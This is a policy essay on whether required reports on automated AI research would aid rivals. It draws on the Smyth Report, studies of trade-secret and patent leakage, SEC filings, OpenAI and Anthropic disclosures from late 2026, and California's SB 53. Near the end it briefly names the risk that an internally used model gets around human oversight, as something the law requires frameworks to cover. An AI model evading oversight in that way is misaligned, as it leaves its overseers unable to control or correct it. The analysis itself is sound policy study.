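An official report that agrees with stolen documents should make them more credible, but how much more depends on how likely planted documents would be to agree with it too. Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks a spy's file is equally likely to be genuine or planted, then finds that ten facts in it match the Smyth Report. A genuine file would almost certainly match. If a planted file had only a 10% chance of matching, the probability that the file is genuine would rise from 50% to 91%. But the government that wrote the report would also have written the planted file, and a careful deceiver would get the publishable facts right and lie about the rest. If a planted file had an 80% chance of matching, the probability would rise only to 56%.

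The most valuable stolen information was about implosion, and the Smyth Report contained nothing on it. Fuchs and Hall corroborated each other on implosion much more directly than the report could, since both had told Moscow that plutonium would fail in a gun-type bomb.

There is little direct evidence that the Smyth Report eased Soviet suspicions, and good evidence that they lasted. Beria had every piece of stolen data checked repeatedly and set up parallel laboratories to do it. In November 1945, when the report's Russian translation was already typeset, a Soviet physicist questioned Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb* describes a declassified report to Stalin that contained Bohr's answers and Kurchatov's evaluation of them. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Kurchatov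 prepared the questioning himself, so he evidently still wanted to hear more from someone who had been involved in the project.

Beria also distrusted his own scientists, so a published book was unlikely to satisfy him. When they started their first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. After the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, he asked a physicist who had watched an American test whether the explosion looked the same.

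### The deleted sentence

The Army printed about a thousand copies of the report for release in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a new edition in September. Most of the differences were cosmetic, such as full first names in place of initials. But Groves had one sentence removed from a passage on reactor "poisoning".

A reactor makes plutonium by keeping a chain reaction going, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Some of the fragments absorb neutrons, and if they absorb too many, the reaction stops. Both editions explained this general problem, but only the August edition added that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles", the reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

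In 1948 an American physicist, Arnold Kramish, compared the Russian translation with the originals. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their translation included the deleted sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had studied the report in great detail, and that the Americans had to assume the Soviets had the warning about Hanford.

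Many accounts go further and claim that the deletion showed readers which sentence mattered. This is plausible, because someone with only the August edition had to pick out one important sentence from a whole book, while someone who compared the two editions needed to look only at the few places where they differed. But the translation doesn't prove that this happened. A translator who began with the August version and later checked it against the Princeton one might have kept the sentence for completeness. The 1945 British edition also contained the sentence, so the attempt to withdraw it was bound to fail.

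It is also unclear how much the warning helped. Soviet scientists had it in time, since the translation appeared almost eleven months before they achieved their first chain reaction in December 1946. But they still had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year, because of either the problem it described or other problems.

In his 1962 article, Smyth listed the xenon effect at Hanford among the major secrets that his report had not disclosed. The deleted sentence didn't name xenon as the fission product responsible, so he was right about that detail, but readers of the August edition could already learn that an effect of this kind had almost stopped the plant.

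Complete silence can also reveal information. After the discovery of nuclear fission, British and American physicists stopped publishing on it to avoid helping Germany. Ethan Pollock, a historian of Soviet science writing in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, describes how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that his own article had drawn no response in American journals. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and he eventually wrote to Stalin. He had learned nothing from the missing articles about how to build a bomb, but the status information he inferred was enough to make him demand a Soviet programme.

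### How much time it saved

The case that the report gave away little rests mainly on what it left out. Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, defends it as a statement of what the government could safely release. Smyth wrote that he lost his remaining doubts about publishing when he learned how much the spies had taken. Supporters of AI reporting now make the same argument, though Smyth admitted that nobody could have made it in 1945. He also pointed out that the United States had released no official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union built one quickly anyway. That comparison is imperfect because Fuchs had also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb.

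In 1947, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security. Eisenhower also thought it had revealed too much, including the locations of the production plants. Gordin doesn't call publication a mistake, but his evidence helps the critics' case. He told the Carnegie Council that espionage was less important than people tend to think because so much was public, and that the Soviets learned from both what the Americans included and what they left out.

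Nobody has a good estimate of how many months the report saved. The best-known estimate is for espionage instead. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, rather than in 1949. That estimate presumably assumes the Smyth Report was still published, so it measures what spying added to publication. Judging the report would require estimating when the Soviets would have tested a bomb with the spies but without the report. Barton Bernstein, another historian in the symposium, writes that it remains unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because important parts of the Soviet story are still secret.

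The Soviet project was short of uranium as well as knowledge, and in 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get enough. Soviet scientists then found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reportedly said that this had saved a year on the first reactor, so the find may have helped the project as much as many pages of secrets did.

### Why a report on AI research would be different

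The Smyth Report described a finished project and contained a lot of information about methods. A report on automated AI research would describe work in progress and contain mostly status information. The Soviet translation is therefore good evidence of what happens when a government publishes the outline of a technique, but poor evidence of what happens when a company publishes a status figure such as a percentage.

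Hiroshima had also revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb worked, before the Smyth Report came out. An AI report, by contrast, might be the first credible public sign that a company had automated much of its research. It could therefore influence foreign decisions more than the Smyth Report did, even though it would contain far less technical detail.

Each issue of a regular report would repeat the problem of the two editions. If a company gave a figure in March and left it out in September, readers could see that it had become sensitive, even if the law allowed the redaction. A confidential report would avoid the wide exposure of 30,000 printed copies, but a foreign service with a source in the regulator's office could still compare filings.

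Groves's main reason for publishing is also hard to apply to an AI company. He could threaten half a million people with the Espionage Act if they went beyond the official account. An AI company has trade-secret law, which has done little to stop researchers in California from taking what they know to a competitor. A report might show employees what they could safely tell outsiders about their work, but they would have little reason to fear saying more.

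The number of atomic bombs the United States owned is a closer parallel to a figure on automated research. That number was status information, and it was surprisingly low: nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to Carnegie Quarterly. Thanks to Fuchs, Moscow knew that the Americans had only a handful, which probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse to be intimidated. Bernstein notes that the government systematically kept the size of the arsenal from Congress, and some legislators complained that they couldn't set a sensible military budget without it. Kokotajlo's comparison holds up well here, because Congress would have learned much more than Stalin from a number published in 1946. But the arsenal grew to 56 bombs in 1948, and Fuchs stopped passing on information that summer, so an annual public count would have shown Moscow the increase just as it lost its source.

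## Patents: how fast secrets leaked and what earlier publication added

The Smyth Report is a single case, and nobody can know how the Soviet programme would have gone without it. Economists have studied much larger samples, because thousands of companies keep secrets from one another and governments sometimes change what companies must publish. Their work gives rough estimates of how fast commercial secrets leaked and better estimates of what official publication added.

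### How long secrets lasted

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly technology leaks between companies. Using data from 100 American firms, he found that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

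A decision to develop a product is closer to status information than to method information. Surprisingly, such decisions did not leak faster than technical details, which take much longer to explain. But the times that the two kinds of leak took may be measured from different starting points. Technical details can leak only once they exist, so rivals may have learned them long after hearing about the decision. Rivals can also learn these details by buying the product and taking it apart.

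If new techniques halve the computing power a model needs every eight months, as in the figures RAND cites, a developer using year-old techniques needs about 2.8 times as much computing power as the leader for the same result (2^(12/8)). At 18 months it needs about 4.8 times as much. A report on current techniques could therefore still add a lot, even if secrets leak completely within a year. AI secrets probably leak faster than those in Mansfield's survey, given how often researchers change employers and talk, but nobody has repeated the survey for AI companies.

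A rival might hear about a technique within a year but need several more years to build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate how long ideas take to move from one firm's work into another's. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

### Engineers who traded secrets

Some of the leakage was deliberate. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, reports that engineers at American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, helped one another with technical problems. (He is not the Frank von Hippel who defended the Smyth Report.) For the study, first published in 1987, he interviewed managers at eleven firms. He chose the four largest and six at random, and added Quanex because other firms had told him it behaved differently.

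All the firms except Quanex said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone from another mill whom he had met at a conference. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. But engineers would refuse to share information they thought was vital to their employer.

Von Hippel explains this with a simple model. A piece of know-how earns a firm *R* if its rival also has it, and *R* + Δ*R* if the rival doesn't. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. If both keep quiet, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. If both share, each has two pieces and earns 2*R*. Sharing therefore earns more when *R* is larger than Δ*R*. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, each firm earns 20 by sharing and 14 by keeping quiet. If Δ*R* is 15, sharing still earns 20 but keeping quiet earns 25.

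A firm that takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing back gets the highest payoff, 2*R* + Δ*R*, but it can expect no help next time. Managers at two mills, Bayou Steel and Chaparral, told von Hippel that the exchange had to be reciprocal.

The value of a secret can also change over time. Aerospace engineers reported that they normally shared know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again after someone had won it.

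If engineers behave this way, the secrets that leak through conversation are mostly the least important ones. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton, about half the cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981, because only it could roll a particular shape of steel. The firm was generally open with its competitors, but it kept this technique secret for several years, far longer than Mansfield's average. It apparently lost the secret when its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

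Von Hippel suggested that the rapid leaks Mansfield found might have been trading on a massive scale. If so, they would have favoured established competitors, who had something to offer in return. A small open-source developer has less to trade, and a foreign agent has to pretend to be a useful colleague. Anyone can read a public report without offering anything. But some of the other leaks at the mills didn't require a trade either. Suppliers who came to sell or repair equipment noticed how a mill had modified it and spread the news, and customers saw the machinery on tours.

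Von Hippel relied on what managers told him, and the amount of trading varied by industry. He found little among makers of powdered metals, and Quanex told him that secrecy was normal among producers of specialty steel.

### Publishing patents two years earlier

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly. In return, the inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Before 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which then took about three and a half years on average. It never published rejected applications.

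The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the U.S. patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Applicants could opt out if they gave up foreign protection, and about 9% of those who later received a patent did so.

The debate over the Act resembled the current one over AI reports. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle invention. The Act's supporters in Congress complained that, because of secrecy, American researchers didn't know what their foreign competitors were working on and wasted money duplicating it.

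Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, measured what the Act changed. They could not simply compare patents from before and after it, because the dot-com crash came at about the same time and may have changed what people invented. Instead they took 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the Act did not affect these "twins". The estimated effect is

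(US after − US before) − (European after − European before).

Anything that made later inventions more or less worth citing should have affected both twins equally, so it cancels out.

| Outcome for US patents | Change relative to the European twins |
|---|---|
| Citations by others within five years of publication | 5.7% more |
| Citations by others within ten years of publication | 14.7% more |
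| Time from filing to the first few citations | 25% to 29% shorter |
| Overlap with a typical later patent in the same field | 12% more |
| Overlap with the most similar later patents | 2.1% less |

The reduction in delay is partly automatic, because nobody can cite an application that is still secret. Earlier publication doesn't automatically increase the number of citations, though, because the count starts only when the document becomes public. The increase took time to appear. Over the first three years, citations to US patents fell relative to their twins, probably because the old count started when the office granted the patent, which usually brings a burst of attention.

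Anyone could read the European version of nearly all these inventions 18 months after filing, usually in English, yet publishing them again in the United States increased their use by others. This is a serious problem for the argument that a report does no harm if its contents have already leaked. These inventions were more exposed than a leaked secret, because an official body had published them in full, but many inventors had apparently not looked at them.

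US publication added more when the other version of the patent was harder to find and read. When Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins (patents on the same inventions filed in Japan), the delay before the first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% when they used European twins. But US publication made very little difference for inventions filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an international system that publishes applications in one shared repository. It also did not consistently lead companies to cite their own earlier patents more often, since they already knew about them.

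These exceptions help defenders of disclosure in one important case, when an intelligence service already reads a company's internal messages. That service is in much the same position as an inventor using the shared repository. A rival that could find the information with some effort, but hasn't, is more like the American inventor who never checked the European files.

Citations are an imperfect measure of use, partly because patent examiners add some of them. Licences are better evidence, because a company has to pay for them. Hegde and Luo's *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018) found that after the Act, companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner, often shortly after publication at 18 months.

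Publication at 18 months mattered even though rivals learned the details of new products within a year, perhaps because leaks and publications reach different people. Direct competitors hire one another's staff and meet at the same conferences, while a published patent also reaches people without those connections. Consistent with this, overlap increased between patents that were related but not close, and foreign inventors' patents, which had fewer other ways to become known in the United States, gained the most citations. The 18 months may also start earlier than the year does, since a company can file for a patent long before it has a product whose details can leak.

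### Whether publication made companies spend more

Hegde and colleagues found some evidence that bears on Kokotajlo's claim that announcements won't make rivals race harder. The Act brought publication forward most in fields where the patent office had been slowest. Companies with patents in fields where publication moved up by about 16 months more than elsewhere increased their research spending by about 4% relative to other companies.

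The estimate combines a company's response to its rivals' disclosures with its response to having to disclose its own inventions. The increase was largest in fields where inventors build on one another's work quickly and in fields where more applicants opted out of publication, presumably because they valued secrecy. AI has both features. But the sample consisted of ordinary listed companies, and an AI developer already buying every chip it can get may be unable to spend another 4%.

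Patents also differ from the proposed AI reports, which makes it hard to apply these effects to AI. Patents explain methods, which status figures don't. Once a patent was granted, its owner could also claim royalties for a competitor's use of the invention between publication and grant. An AI company couldn't charge a rival for acting on its figures.

### Do competitors read compulsory reports?

The reports that listed American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are closer to status reports, covering finances, spending, risks and plans. In *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) studied who reads them by matching internet addresses in the logs of the SEC's public database to their owners. They could track 579 companies' downloads of competitors' filings between 2004 and 2015.

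These downloads predicted what companies did next, even though much of the text in the filings is boilerplate, most of it describes the past, and managers have private sources of their own. Those were good reasons to expect the downloads to matter little, and they are close to the argument that leaks make AI reports redundant. When a company's downloads of a rival's filings were one standard deviation higher, the odds that it would buy that rival the following year were more than 50% higher. Companies also moved their research and capital spending towards the levels of the rivals they had read about, but made their products more different from those rivals' products.

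The companies copied a rival's research spending more closely when the two companies' products were less alike, which is also when a company probably knows less about its rival from other sources. A research budget is status information, so this finding is more direct evidence than the patent study that a published figure can influence how much others spend. Bernard and colleagues quote a 2017 remark by Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, on the appeal of a rival's annual report: "it's the greatest depth you're going to get, and it's accurate."

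Still, the downloads may not have caused the decisions. A company that has already decided to buy a competitor will download that competitor's filings. The sample also left out internet addresses that rarely used the database, and its companies were larger than average. The study shows that some competitors read compulsory reports and probably use them, but it doesn't show how common this is.

Companies also read more of their rivals' filings when they had more to invest in. After the US government cut spending from 2011, government contractors' downloads of these filings fell by about 59% relative to other companies' downloads. If AI developers behave the same way, they will read one another's reports most closely when investment is booming and the race is most intense.

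## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures revealed in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the kind of internal figures a mandatory report might contain, although no law required them to. OpenAI disclosed how often its agents finish research tasks and how fast the basic training of its models was improving. Anthropic responded with its own figures, including a limit on how much computing power most of its recent models had needed. Nobody could build a model from any of these figures. Outsiders had already estimated some of them fairly well but had got at least one badly wrong.

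### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI explained its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier looks for evidence of whether a coding agent completed the task a researcher gave it, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. On November 18, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated the share of tasks its agents completed without human intervention.

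| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Suppose it did the same in November, and that the classifier could establish the outcome of only 60 in every 100 tasks. A success rate of 46% would then mean about 28 known successes, and the true number could be anywhere from 28 to 68. The mix of tasks also changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

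Before September, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued from this one number that coding agents probably made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. METR lists his inference in its *Notes*. AInauten's *Research acceleration*, a short commentary on the September figures, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says the debate had run on anecdotes until then. By November, anyone who had read OpenAI's September post also knew that its agents' success rates had generally risen from January to July. A foreign analyst would therefore have expected another rise and learned mainly how large it was.

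The overall percentages would not help anyone reproduce OpenAI's work, but the breakdown by type of task might help a little. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. A rival could respond by having its own agents monitor training runs before giving them other work. It could probably have learned to do this by testing Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI sells access to. The low figure may be more useful to a recruiter or a spy, because it suggests which engineers OpenAI still needs.

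Some of the researchers' interview statements came closer to revealing methods. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A competitor that used agents only to carry out its researchers' ideas now had a reason to ask the agents for ideas too.

The spending figures could influence a rival's budget. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three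 months of access to frontier agents. Listed companies have moved their research spending towards that of rivals whose filings they read. If AI companies do the same, these may be the most consequential numbers in the post.

### A share OpenAI did not spell out

Readers can also combine published figures to work out one that the company never stated. OpenAI's September post reported that in the week after August 7, when it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all these chips before the restriction.

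Let *A* be the number of chips on Astra-class models just before that fall and *B* the number on all the others. Then

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. OpenAI gave these percentages to show that safety restrictions shift computing power to other work, but they also tell a competitor how the company divided its chips between its most advanced models and the rest. The quarter covers a brief and unusual period, so it has limited value. Still, a reviewer who checked each percentage separately might have seen no reason to remove any of them. The rule for the Smyth Report, which considered each fact separately, had the same weakness.

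### How well a model predicts text

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a more technical record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability *p* that it assigns to "chocolate". Over a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

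L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. If a model's loss is L, e^−L is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it gives to the token that actually comes next.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
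| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 had already disclosed that it relied on loss more than on benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. But companies rarely publish their loss values. Loss measures pretraining separately from the reinforcement learning that follows, whereas the released product shows only their combined effect.

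### What an exact series adds to a rumour

Two days later, METR published a calculation from OpenAI's numbers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster.

Nobody could get that result from gossip, because a rate of change depends on small differences between measurements. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 over nine months. Suppose a spy hears one value from the start of that period and one from the end, and each could be off by 0.05 in either direction. The true fall could then be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.217, or between 0.02 and 0.29 a year. The lower end is about the old rate, so the spy couldn't tell whether progress had sped up. If both values were accurate to within 0.005,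 the rate would have to be between 0.14 and 0.17 a year, which is clearly faster than the old rate.

The exact series also allows a forecast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The forecast may well be wrong, since it extends a trend of a few months. But it would give a rival government deciding whether to hurry a date to plan for, which it could not get from a general statement like "pretraining is going well again".

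Well-informed outsiders already knew roughly what had happened. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It was also common knowledge, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. On this account, the bend in METR's line mostly reflects the release of a backlog of research. But gw wrote this after seeing the chart, when it was easier to pick out the rumours that fit. Raschka had been saying since 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, and he welcomed the record because a closed laboratory had "finally" backed this up. The record gave people who already agreed with him a number and some added confidence, but only those who had believed in the plateau had to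 change their minds.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, infers something closer to method from the curve. He notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved sharply. A competitor learns from this which stage of training to examine for new ideas, but not what OpenAI changed.

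The curve may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that it did not correct for this. If a newer model divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay the same even though the model has improved. The early part of the curve would then be too flat, and the true acceleration would be less than sevenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

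Broader indices of what models can do did not show the same acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR suggested a hypothesis on December 5: models differ in how much they gain from producing several tokens of output, which might explain the discrepancy. A foreign official who read "seven times faster" as a statement about AI in general could badly overestimate OpenAI's progress, and might fund a crash programme as a result.

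### Anthropic's training runs were smaller than outsiders thought

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's loss curve. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted a second disclosure on X at almost the same time, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced). McCandlish wrote that people often overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models, and that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to perform 10^26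 operations.

In this case, the estimates that most people relied on were wrong, and gossip and staff moves had not corrected them, whatever foreign intelligence services knew. A competitor without spies would have overestimated how many chips it needed. Suppose it had enough chips for 10^26 operations and thought a model like Claude took three times as many. It would have had no reason to try to build one until McCandlish's post appeared.

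If a model's performance depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, anyone who overestimated the computing power threefold also underestimated the efficiency threefold. From the correction, a rival can therefore infer that Anthropic's methods are better than the rival thought, and roughly by how much, without learning what they are. DeepSeek was in a similar position after OpenAI released o1.

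McCandlish referred to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that this could leave out the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. A rival therefore can't conclude that it could match Anthropic's best model with 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes it more informative than a figure for pretraining alone.

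backslashN was more worried about arms control. Some proposals for an international agreement would let developers publish their techniques because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors have more sites to find and a government that wants to cheat has an easier time hiding one. The figure tells that government what size of cluster to consider. It also tells the people designing the agreement that they may have set their threshold too high, and they would have been planning with the wrong number if Anthropic had kept quiet.

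Chinese readers had an account of all this within hours, when 机器之心 published an article at 6:35 the next morning, Beijing time. The article describes loss curves as the cards that frontier laboratories guard most closely. It also notes three points at the end of Anthropic's charts, labelled as internal models from August, September and November, none of which the public could use. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A Chinese company could not have learned this through distillation or product testing. The article shows that Chinese observers read the disclosure carefully, but not that any laboratory or ministry changed its plans.

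### What Anthropic withheld a month earlier

Anthropic had been much less open in November. It let METR see internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also shown METR an unpublished document containing some results of its internal monitoring for signs of such acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

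Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted material in the November assessment included Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic judged them too sensitive to publish, then published them a month later, after its main competitor had released equivalent figures. They would have been about as useful to a rival in either month, but withholding them would have become more awkward because Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI.

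Outsiders drew conclusions despite the redactions. METR could still publish its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, relied on the public text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had told investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

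METR had also replaced the names of some models with numbers. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared their dates and scores with those of public models and guessed that two of them were different versions of models already on sale and that another, Model 4, belonged to the Mythos family. One person made these guesses with a coding agent and no stolen documents. Hiding a model's name does little good if the report gives its date and its score to a decimal place.

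Some of the acceleration was visible without METR's report. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argued that public scores on Epoch AI's index already showed Anthropic's pace roughly doubling in late 2025. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no sign of it. But public scores could not show why Anthropic had sped up. nostalgebraist suspected that it had adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, while METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change. Outsiders could therefore already learn a lot about how fast Anthropic was moving, but much less about how much of that speed was due to automated research, which is what a reporting law would cover.

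### Why the companies published

Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. This is the best available testimony on the exposure that disclosure adds, because he knew what the figures contained and had to bear the consequences of publishing them.

A risk that OpenAI can tolerate may be too great for the United States. If a report helps China's government as well as Anthropic, OpenAI bears only part of the harm. It also benefits from publishing in ways unrelated to safety, because impressive figures attract staff, customers and investors and can support a company's position on policy. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that the September figures coincided with Pachocki's call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory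 safety rules. OpenAI itself argued that companies should have to track their progress in public.

Reciprocity probably helped too, since OpenAI could read Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after publishing its own. But unlike the steel engineers, who traded know-how in private, the two companies published their curves, so Chinese laboratories got both without giving anything in return.

The companies also chose figures that were relatively safe to share. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so rivals can't test their models on the same text to see whether they are ahead. It did not plot the same curve against the computing power used for each model, which Raschka would have liked to see and which would have shown how efficient OpenAI's methods were. In September the company said it would weigh future transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information.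 Because the companies chose what to publish, the fact that it did little obvious harm is weak evidence about the effects of a law that specified which figures they must publish.

A company's freedom to choose which figures it publishes also makes them less credible. Suppose it tracks ten measures of progress, each with a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck when nothing important has changed, and that real progress always shows. If a law had named one measure in advance, an impressive result would be ten times as likely with real progress as without it. If the company can publish whichever measure looks best, the chance of at least one lucky result is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), so an impressive result is only about 1.5 times as likely with real progress as without it. That is weaker evidence than a rumour, for which this report earlier assumed a factor of 3.

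AInauten raises the same doubt more plainly, since OpenAI is reporting on agents it sells. But OpenAI also published unflattering results. Its agents failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved code for serving models, its researchers complained about "AI slop", and its loss curve was nearly flat for most of three years. A suspicious reader has more reason to trust these admissions than the 46%. They are also more useful to a rival, because they show where OpenAI is still weak.

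## What required reports on automated AI research would add

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves which figures to publish in late 2026. Several governments now require reports from AI developers, but none of the rules described below would have forced either company to publish those figures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American think tank AEI. The California and New York laws bear on automated research because they require developers to tell the state about the risks of using their own models internally, but developers need only submit a summary, which stays confidential.

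### What the law requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

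Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary could leave out how much of the company's research is done by AI. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify which facts about internal use a company should disclose.

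The office must restrict the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law, to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the office send reports of safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal use. A foreign service with one source in the office could therefore learn more from the summaries than the legislators who passed the law could.

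An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

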